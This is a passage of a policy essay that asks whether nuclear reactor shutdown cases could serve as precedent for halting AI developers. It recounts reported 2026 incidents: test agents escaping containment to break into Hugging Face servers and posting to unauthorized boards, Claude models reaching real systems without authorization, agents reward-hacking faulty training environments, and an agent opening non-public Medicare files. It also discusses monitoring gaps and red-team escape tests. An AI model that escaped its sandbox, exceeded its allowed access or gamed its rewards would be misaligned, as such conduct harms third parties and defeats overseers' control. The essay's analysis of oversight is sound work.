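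On April 2 the Commission also approved replacing 8 of the 11 procedures that inspectors use for security inspections. It is too early to say whether the new procedures will make it easier or harder to catch a sleeping guard. In a published vote on the wider overhaul, one commissioner supported giving resident inspectors more flexibility but warned that "the devil will be in the details".

The 2011 statement was still the NRC's policy in May 2026, and it remains unenforceable. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reported that on July 1 the agency proposed a rule that would change reactor licensing, safety oversight and siting. Public comments closed on August 31, and a final rule is due in December, according to Marlin's forum post *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). By December 2028, the NRC's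 staff plan to finish their own review of whether the reduced inspections work.

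## AI developers, 2024 to 2026: organizational failures, voluntary pauses and legal powers

No American agency licenses AI developers as the NRC licenses reactor owners, so most of what the public learns about how OpenAI and Anthropic are run comes from former employees, journalists and the companies themselves. In 2026 both companies published accounts of warnings that their staff had missed or dismissed. Both also suspended parts of their work without being ordered to by a regulator, in one case for only 11 days. The European Union can now take a model off its market, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act provide only for fines.

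### OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity and that he had not known about the provision. OpenAI dropped the provision and released most former employees from their promises. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Altman may have signed them without reading the clause, but the documents made it harder to explain the agreements as a mistake by junior staff.

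In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to let staff raise concerns about risk with the board, regulators and the public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law would not help them much, because it mainly covers illegal conduct and the law did not yet regulate many of the dangers that worried them. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could also discourage employees from contacting regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

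The agreements show that OpenAI used money to keep former employees quiet, but not that a particular safety fault went unreported as a result. Nobody had established a pattern of retaliation like the one at Millstone.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its unreleased models could hack. It ran them as "agents", programs that work through a task on their own over many steps, and switched off some of the safeguards used in the versions customers get. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and ran their own code on 41 of its servers.

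OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, which took place from July 11 to 13. In late May an internal team noticed an agent posting on an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced the activity to a hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity took down an internal service. The security team opened an incident and repaired the service, but the leaders responsible did not understand that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. The tests resumed on July 7.

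Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI noticed new suspicious activity on July 19, began stopping the tests that day and realized on July 20 that its own agents were responsible for the attack.

On August 26, OpenAI published two slightly different judgements of its response. Its technical report said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its summary for general readers, said that they "should have". The second version admits a fault, and the facts support it, because staff had twice connected agents to the message board and the tests went ahead anyway.

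The people who saw the warnings seem to have worked in different parts of the company from those who could have acted on them. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. It probably did not have adequate rules in June if it still needed to write them in August. However, neither document describes managers who knew what the agents were doing and tolerated it, whereas the NRC found that managers at Peach Bottom had tolerated misconduct they knew about.

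OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flagged dangerous behaviour. They covered many of its training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these tests. The company estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, since OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing what had happened.

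Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found it had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents in training when they exploited faults in their environment to finish a task. This taught the agents that cheating could earn a reward.

#### What outsiders were allowed to examine

OpenAI asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their staff read about 1,300 records of agents at work, including the agents' reasoning, and took no payment from OpenAI. They worked at its offices for a total of six days, according to beSpacific (2026), a blog that reprinted the opening of their report. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

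The independent investigation had a narrow scope. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13. The missed warnings of May and June fell outside that period. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs.

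The investigators could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but they had to rely on OpenAI's own account of how its staff had handled the warnings. The admissions are credible because companies rarely invent failures of this kind, but OpenAI chose what to admit. It has not published the on-call staff's reasons for letting the June run continue.

Two later developments could fill some of the gaps. In August the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states asked it to preserve documents, Axios reported. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

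### Anthropic's checks on its tests and training

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests run by an outside partner. Someone had left internet access open by mistake. Anthropic began looking for such cases only after OpenAI's disclosure, so its routine checks had not found them.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of "operational security" as well as the models' behaviour. The company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the correct configuration of the test setting. It monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

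Anthropic's account of its training reveals more about the organization. Much of a model's later training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks in artificial environments and receives rewards for success. If an environment is faulty, the model may learn to cheat. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Automated monitors flagged some faulty ones, but human reviewers dismissed those flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

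Production had outpaced inspection, a problem a nuclear inspector would recognize. Anthropic suspects, but has not proved, that imperfect quality control contributed to the summer's incidents. The company deliberately trained one model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and that model attacked systems in simulations. Its released models misbehaved less in the same simulations, which suggests that quality control had prevented something worse.

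Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had published the audit results alongside its models, so customers and officials had no warning either.

### The 84 days before OpenAI told Australia

OpenAI's most serious reporting failure concerned a different incident, on June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia). An OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending opened non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The files included aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

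OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10. That was 84 days after the incident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. For about the first eight weeks, OpenAI seems not to have known what the agent had done. But its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the Australian government released on November 23. OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before emailing Services Australia.

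Unlike the first delay, which was a failure of supervision, the second was a decision. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On October 6 Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he blamed the "novelty of this situation" and said OpenAI had learned to notify people even when it had only partial information.

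Novelty is a weak excuse for a delay that began on August 12, because three weeks earlier OpenAI had told Hugging Face about its agents' involvement on the same day it made the connection. The volume of cases may have been a bigger problem, since the company was searching billions of agent runs for similar incidents and had notified more than 100 organizations by October. Even so, OpenAI could have sent the agency an early notice before finishing the search.

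OpenAI added to the problem by sending its notice to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day. The Australian government was slow too, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the incident. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the incident without the email.

On September 16, six days after that email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware points out that the framework puts incidents affecting other organizations on a "Slow Track", partly for security reasons, which may explain the omission. Delaying publication of the details can protect a victim while it repairs a weakness, but that does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

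Australia responded with a taskforce that is examining, among other things, whether OpenAI broke the law. The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027 and is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a reporting requirement.

### What the companies paused in 2026

Both companies stopped some of their own work during the year. The table separates the pauses by what each company gave as its reason.

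| Company and start | What stopped | How long | Main stated reason | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | Faulty environments and a review process that could not keep up | A rebuilt system, with every repaired environment certified again |
| OpenAI, July 20 | A computing service used for training, and research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied by task | Security of the research setting | Tighter controls, applied task by task |
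| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Security and monitoring, after the break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model | Stronger research security and wider monitoring |
| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Outside hacking tests, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training | Security of the tests and the models' behaviour | New monitors and rules for testing partners |
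| OpenAI, September 20 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days | A model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Repairs after the company attacked its own systems |

OpenAI first shut down the computing service and then resumed work gradually, Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until August 28, according to its later *Path to Astra* (2026). Smaller training runs and tests continued throughout. The company wrote in *Pacing our model development* that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

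By August 31, when Anthropic described its measures, it had resumed most reinforcement learning and both kinds of hacking test, but some of its riskiest training environments were still paused.

These pauses disrupted work at both companies. OpenAI reported substantial delays to its research and estimated that the new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. During its spring effort, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, stopped developing most new product features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before resuming normal work. But both companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to restart, and their announcements do not name the executive or committee that made the decision.

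Neither company halted work because it doubted that its managers were fit to run the company. Anthropic's April freeze comes closest, since part of the problem was that its review process had fallen behind production. But Anthropic froze changes to the environments and left its managers in charge of the repair. OpenAI's pauses concerned the security of its research setting and, increasingly, the behaviour and abilities of its models. It changed its rules for handling warnings during the pauses, but did not publicly make restarting conditional on proof that the new rules worked.

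#### The restart of October 1

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1 and described the restart publicly on October 23. It had previously had teams of agents try to escape its research environment. They succeeded through previously unknown faults, and the company made repairs. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company's conclusion that it found no way onto the internet that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". The word "trivially" leaves open the possibility of a harder route, although few security tests could rule one out.

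The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research published the results of a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. The review found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

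In September OpenAI had promised to slow or stop development whenever continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It cited the summer pause as evidence that it meant this. The pause shows that the company will accept some delay after a serious incident, but OpenAI still decides what counts as unacceptable, and it restarted in October without needing an outside body's approval.

### What the law allows

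Leaving aside Illinois's SB 315 and the audit laws that California passed in 2026, the main measures in December 2026 compare as follows.

| Measure | Does it protect employees who report? | Can organizational failure alone justify a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, through the EU's general whistleblower law | Not as such, but a breach of the Act's duties can lead to removal of a model from the EU market |
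| California's SB 53 | Yes, mainly those who work on the most serious risks | No; the state can seek fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | Not itself; the state's general whistleblower law applies | No; the state can seek fines |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill | It would | No |
| White House accord | It creates no legal protection | No; it is voluntary |

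#### The European Union

The AI Act gives the European Commission the strongest powers in the table. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can demand documents, test a model and require its developer to comply. Where necessary, it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn from the EU market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

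The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A company that neglected these duties could in principle lose access to the EU market before its model had hurt anyone. But the European Commission would have to identify a breach of a duty, and the Act does not require companies to maintain a good safety culture.

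The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closer to one. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The code's suggested signs of such a culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and a policy of not retaliating against people who do. Millstone's overseers looked for much the same things. But the code is voluntary, and a company can try to show compliance in another way.

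An order to withdraw a model would end its sale in the EU but would not necessarily stop its developer from training the next one. The Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers their internal governance, and to follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. California can therefore penalize some organizational failures before an accident happens, but only if the company has broken a commitment in its framework or another requirement of the law.

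SB 53 also bars developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law, and from using contracts to silence them. Large developers must give those employees an anonymous way to report inside the company. These provisions address much of what OpenAI's employees complained about in 2024. Their main weakness is that they cover only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw the same danger might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

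The duty to report incidents is also narrow. It covers a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and a few other serious events. The Medicare case caused no known injury, so SB 53 probably would not have required OpenAI to report it. Any report would have gone to California rather than Australia.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban, the provision closest to a power to stop a release, when they amended the act.

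#### Washington

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and House members introduced a matching bill. It would cover employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. They could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and these rights could not be waived in an employment agreement. The bill would close much of the gap the 2024 letter described, because it would protect employees who report dangers that no other law prohibits. It would not give any agency power over a company's operations.

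The White House accord of September 29, 2026, deals more directly with how companies are run. President Trump signed it with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor with free access might catch a warning like the one OpenAI's staff set aside in June, but the accord gives the government no power to fine or halt a company that ignores the auditor.

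## Whether the reactor cases can serve as a precedent for AI developers

The NRC's orders have no legal force over AI companies, so Peach Bottom and Millstone cannot bind anyone in the way that a court ruling binds later courts. They could be a precedent in a looser sense, as evidence that a government can halt a company because of how it is run and get a safer company back. For that argument to work for AI developers, six things have to be true:

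1. Organizational failure can by itself remove the grounds for trusting a company with a dangerous activity.
2. The regulator can prove the failure with evidence that others can check.
3. There is a definite activity to stop, and stopping it removes most of the danger.
4. A halt leads the company to repair its faults instead of hiding them.
5. Someone competent can judge the repair.
6. Some authority can order the halt, and the people affected can bear the cost.

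### Whether organizational failure was enough by itself

| | Peach Bottom | Millstone |
|---|---|---|
| Who stopped the reactors | The NRC, by order | The owner, for refuelling and equipment problems |
| Duties breached | Staying attentive, following procedures, correcting faults | Following the safety report, analysing changes, not retaliating against employees |
| Part played by equipment | Not a ground for the order | A main reason for the long shutdown |
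| Organizational finding | Managers knew of the sleeping or should have known, and did not stop it | Managers discouraged employees from raising concerns |

Peach Bottom is good evidence that a regulator can halt a plant whose equipment works, but it is not evidence that a regulator can halt a company that has broken no rules. According to the NRC's transcript, its chairman, Lando Zech, told a public meeting on the plant that he was convinced people were the key to safe operation. But the shutdown order cited operators' breaches of their licence duties and the company's repeated failure to correct such breaches, rather than relying on that general belief.

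Millstone is weaker evidence. The October 1996 order came closest to resting on purely organizational grounds, because it cited no accident or failed system caused by employees' silence. But the reactors were already shut down, and a separate order required outside engineers to check their design. The NRC therefore never had to decide whether a frightened workforce alone could justify keeping three working reactors idle, as it would have if the design had been sound.

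Both halts also depended on the rule that a reactor may run only while the NRC has reasonable assurance of safety. In the United States, an AI developer can train or run a model without anyone's assurance that it is safe. A legislature would have to require such assurance before a regulator could halt a developer by withdrawing it.

Some of the most worrying organizations might still escape. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a company can complete every safety process and still drift toward disaster. The idea comes from research on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. On earlier shuttle flights, engineers had seen damage to the seals in the booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

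If they are right, a badly run AI developer may have no breach on its record. Peach Bottom is a weak precedent for halting such a company, because it supports a halt only when a company keeps breaching its duties, its managers know or should know about the breaches, and it has already failed to fix the problems.

### Whether outsiders could check the evidence

At Peach Bottom, inspectors could see whether an operator was awake only on the nights they were there, and they depended on witnesses for the previous months. An AI developer can keep much better records. If its systems log what each agent did, when a monitor raised an alert and who dismissed it, an investigator can reconstruct what happened on a night shift months earlier.

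Those records are difficult to access. NRC inspectors could enter the control room the day after the report arrived. METR and Redwood Research read OpenAI's records by invitation, under an agreement that excluded the company's safeguards from their investigation. Logs can also have gaps, as the two groups found in a separate review of OpenAI's systems.

An investigator also needs a standard to compare the records with. At Millstone, engineers could compare the plant with its safety report. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. Before releasing a powerful system, a developer would write a "national security case" making specific claims about it. Any event that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. For example,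 if a company claimed that its staff reviewed every serious alert within an hour, a week of unread alerts would be an incident even if nobody was harmed.

Regulators would still need people to tell them where to look. Outside engineers did this at Peach Bottom, and an AI developer's contractors could do the same. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would cover contractors, unpaid advisers and interns. According to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, it would also let them share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies, though not with the public. This matters because the best evidence of how a developer supervises its models is likely to be confidential.

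The evidence for an AI halt could be at least as good as the NRC's, if the law gave someone the right to collect it.

### What a regulator would stop

Shutting down a reactor removes most of its danger, but no single step would do the same for an AI developer. The developer trains models, uses them internally, sells access to them and stores their weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

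| What the regulator stops | Danger it removes | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Training | New models with new dangerous abilities | Everything existing models can do |
| Internal use | Agents escaping the control of the company's own staff | Customers' use, and theft of the weights |
| Public service | Misuse and accidents through the company's own products | Internal agents, and copies of the model elsewhere |
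| Storage of the weights, by deleting them | Future theft of that model | Copies that someone has already taken or published |

A company must keep guarding stored model weights, as it must guard the fuel in a shut reactor. The fuel gives off less heat over time and is hard to carry away, but weights do not decay, and a thief can copy them without removing the original.

David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, sits on INPO's independent advisory board. In KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, he distinguishes the risk of operating a technology from the risk of inventing it. He thinks nuclear power mainly offers lessons about operating a technology, and that genetic engineering, where a new organism might escape from a laboratory, is a closer parallel for inventing one.

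The Hugging Face break-in involved both risks. The model was new and unreleased, but the damage occurred because OpenAI ran agents in a test environment that failed to contain them. Stopping those agents would have prevented the attack, whereas closing ChatGPT to the public would have made no difference. Stopping internal agents that can run code or reach the internet is probably the closest equivalent to shutting down a reactor. OpenAI's own pauses in 2026 suggest this is practical, at least for a few weeks.

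Outsiders would find a halt at an AI developer harder to verify than a reactor shutdown. A shut reactor sends no electricity to the grid, but a data centre running forbidden agents may look much like one serving customers. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval for advanced models, warns that a firm could secretly use a model internally. An inspector would need the company's computing records and someone who could interpret them.

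Halting one developer also cannot stop others from building a similar model. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, which it calls the best model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023 a model one-fortieth of that size outperformed it. A halt at one company may therefore only delay a danger that comes from what a model can do. It can remove much of the danger that comes from staff ignoring their monitors, because that danger is largely confined to the company. This makes the reactor cases a better precedent for dealing with poor supervision than for dealing with dangerous models.

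### Whether a halt would encourage concealment

A company that fears a halt has a reason to hide anything that might cause one. OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare incident even without that threat. If emailing the Australian government could have led to a halt in its research, OpenAI would have had a much stronger reason to delay the email or never send it.

Neither reactor case tests this objection directly, because neither halt punished a company for disclosing its own faults. Workers made the complaints in both cases.

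Both companies had to look for faults before they could restart their reactors. But Philadelphia Electric's first plan played down the faults at headquarters, and the company produced a better one only after the NRC had suspended its review. A halt therefore leads to repair only if the regulator is prepared to reject a poor plan.

The best answer to the objection is to treat companies that disclose failures differently from those that hide them. A law could protect companies from penalties over what they promptly report, and reserve halts for those that hide failures or repeatedly fail to correct them. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault incident reporting, modelled on a system in American aviation. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the industry should have "a great culture of transparent reporting" about accidents, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working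 to create AI standards body*.

This would not fully remove the problem. A company might honestly report a fault so dangerous that the regulator had to stop the company anyway, and its competitors would notice. The regulator could at least count the report in the company's favour when deciding how soon to let it restart.

### Who could judge the repair

The NRC had long experience of inspecting reactors and could draw on INPO and on engineering firms that knew the technology, but it had no written criteria for restarting Peach Bottom. It also did not consider the matter closed by the vote to restart. Zech told the company that "we will be watching you very closely", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

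An AI regulator would start with far less expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports a shortage of qualified auditors but predicts that enough demand would eventually produce them, as happened with product-testing laboratories. Barkett and colleagues are less hopeful, arguing that people learn to evaluate the most advanced systems by building them, so outsiders fall further behind every year. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that auditors assess an AI company's culture as well as its policies, and check whether the company looks for hidden weaknesses before they cause incidents.

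AI developers would also find it difficult to borrow people from competitors. The utilities that helped Millstone recover served different regions, so they had little to lose by helping. Victor writes in the Los Angeles Times (*There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power*, 2026) that few AI firms will want to part with important employees or risk losing their intellectual property. But he thinks a review body could find enough concerned engineers if it pays them well.

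Anyone assessing an AI developer's safety culture would also have to decide what to measure. The elements of a safety culture do not have predictable effects on risk, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers can learn from past disasters. A company could therefore complete a training course or reorganize a department without becoming safer. The NRC faced the same difficulty at Peach Bottom and partly got around it by testing crews in a simulator.

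An AI regulator could run a better version of that test. It could insert realistic test alerts into the company's monitoring system and record how many the staff opened, how long they took and whether they told someone who could stop the agent. Unlike Peach Bottom's crews in the simulator, the staff would not know which alerts were tests. They might eventually learn to recognize the test alerts, so the regulator would have to keep changing them.

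That test would show whether the staff respond to warnings, but not whether the model is safe. When the NRC allowed Millstone Unit 3 to restart, engineers could calculate how much cooling the reactor needed and check that the pumps could supply it. Nobody can yet state comparable limits for an advanced AI model, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its own audits missed serious misbehaviour. A regulator could reasonably decide that a company had repaired its management and still not know whether to let the company run its newest model.

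### Who could order a halt, and who would pay

The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, but no American agency has an equivalent power. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) considers how the United States could create one, and suggests that existing emergency powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency. To prevent an emergency, it favours a licensing system based partly on the NRC. It argues that the licensing procedure would contain enough safeguards for developers even if they persuaded courts that the First Amendment protects language models as speech.

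The cost of a halt would be harder for an AI developer to manage than for a power plant's owner. Philadelphia Electric bought replacement electricity, so its customers still had power, and they could not easily have switched to another utility. When the state cut the company's rates, shareholders bore part of the loss. A reactor owner could therefore survive a two-year halt, though Millstone's oldest reactor never reopened.

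If a regulator halted an AI developer for two years while its rivals kept improving their models, the developer might have no business to return to. Its customers can switch to a competitor, and its researchers can leave. The rivals could include Chinese companies that an American regulator could not inspect, and some of them might be worse run than the halted company.

A halt for bad management would apply to one company at a time, so governments would not have to persuade the whole industry or China to stop, as they would for a general pause. Well-run competitors would benefit. The prospect of losing customers to them might encourage companies to supervise their agents properly, but it would also make companies fight a halt order much harder than Philadelphia Electric did.

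The length of the halt is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Anthropic have got through pauses of several weeks, but changing attitudes at Peach Bottom took years. A company in a fast-moving market could not wait that long. The regulator would probably have to stop only the most dangerous work and let it resume in stages, as the NRC did with the reactors at Peach Bottom.

### A Peach Bottom order for an invented AI developer

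Suppose a company called Larkfield uses AI agents for much of its programming and research. A monitor raises an alert whenever an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Ten reviewers work each day, and each receives 240 serious alerts in an eight-hour shift, or one every two minutes. Reading an agent's record properly takes ten minutes, so each reviewer can examine only 48 alerts a shift and has to close the other 192 unread.

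This continues for five months. Team leaders see the figures every week. The reviewers twice ask the research director for more staff, but she tells them not to delay work before the next release. One of the unread alerts is about an agent that copied passwords to an outside server. A contractor reports all this to a regulator, whose inspectors confirm it from the company's logs within a week.

In the notice that restated the Peach Bottom order, the NRC set out what its staff had found, who was responsible, what had to stop and what the company had to do before restarting. An order for Larkfield could follow the same pattern.

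| Element | Draft order for Larkfield | Basis at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Staff must review each serious alert, as the company's published safety framework promises | Partial. California can seek a fine if a large developer breaks its own framework |
| Finding | For five months, reviewers closed about 80 percent of serious alerts unread | Partial. The European Commission can demand documents, but has no inspectors stationed at developers |
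| Management knowledge | Team leaders and the research director knew, or should have known, and did not correct it | None as a separate ground for a halt |
| Activity halted | Within 36 hours, Larkfield must stop internal agents that can run code or reach the internet | None in the United States. The EU can withdraw a model from sale, which may not affect internal use |
| Restart test | An approved plan, enough reviewers, secret test alerts, outside confirmation and a return in stages | None. Developers that paused in 2026 set their own tests |

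Larkfield's reviewers could say they were overwhelmed. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, describes how people who monitor hundreds of automated decisions an hour become tired, trust the machine too much and approve its work by reflex. The order need not settle whether the reviewers were careless, because managers had given them five times as much work as they could do, and the weekly figures showed the result. The NRC said that Peach Bottom's managers either "knew and condoned" the conduct or should have known about it, and that description fits Larkfield's managers well.

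The draft lacks the history that the NRC had in 1987. Nobody has fined Larkfield before, and it has not broken a promise to improve. Its managers could ask for a chance to correct the problem, and a fair regulator would probably agree. The regulator could order the company to cut its agents' work by four-fifths until it had hired more reviewers. If alerts fell in proportion, the existing staff could read them all.

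That milder order would remove much of the danger without a full halt. The reasoning behind Peach Bottom would apply if Larkfield then went back to closing alerts unread, or if managers had hidden the figures. Before a regulator can use that reasoning, it needs powers to inspect, warn and fine as well as the power to stop a company. Even if Congress gave an agency the power to halt developers tomorrow, the agency would need time to build the kind of record the NRC relied on.

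### The debate over nuclear models for AI

Writers on AI have borrowed from the nuclear industry for years, though mostly from the history of weapons and international treaties. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The most popular models include the IAEA and arms control agreements. A newer and fairly optimistic group of papers looks at domestic safety regulation, including the NRC. Some of these papers call for developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set threshold, which would put the burden of proof on the company, as reactor licensing does.

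Critics discussed in Hatz's review object that AI has a much wider range of uses than nuclear technology, that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, and that people still disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that such differences can make a comparison useful, because we also learn from finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Her reply applies well to the reactor halts, since the comparison shows that a regulator would first have to decide what to stop at an AI developer, which was easy to decide at a power plant.

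Neither Peach Bottom nor Millstone seems to have come up in this debate. One reason may be that researchers usually learn about organizations from disasters. Barkett and colleagues, for example, use Challenger, Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, partly because investigators documented them thoroughly. The reactor halts are more useful for deciding when to intervene, though they are less well known because no accident followed.

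#### An industry body like INPO

In 2026 the closest discussion was about whether AI companies should create their own version of INPO. Victor argued in the Los Angeles Times that they should, writing that reactor owners began to inspect one another because a bad performer could destroy public confidence in all of them. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, likewise describes the largest AI firms as hostages of one another and the nuclear industry as a blueprint. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, found useful lessons for AI in the industry bodies of nuclear power and aviation.

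After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling, but its co-chairman wanted it in addition to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal (2010) reported. Ellis (2015) asked in the subtitle of *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* why the nuclear arrangement works and why others cannot replicate it. He described an industry that had cancelled 97 plants, lost billions of dollars and suffered a severe loss of public trust. AI companies have not yet had a comparable shock. Victor himself doubts that any incident so far is serious enough to produce strong self-regulation.

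Even in the nuclear industry, several new reactor companies are reluctant to join INPO, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). A similar body for AI developers could face the same reluctance whenever a new developer caught up with the leaders.

Peach Bottom is probably the best test of Victor's proposal, though he does not discuss it in the article. INPO's private warnings and low ratings did not stop the sleeping, and it wrote to the board only after the NRC had shut down the reactors. An industry body can know a lot about a company and still need a regulator to make its managers listen.

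Victor would largely agree. He told KPBS that almost all successful self-regulation happened when a government was ready to step in, and he worries that Washington does not want to regulate AI. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly argues that the White House accord needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Wheeler also argues for more than voluntary controls in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*.

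The AI companies have looked to financial regulation for a model instead. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that oversees American brokers. The new body would test the most powerful systems before release and get most of its money from the industry. In July the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration might agree on such a body. In September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to CNA.

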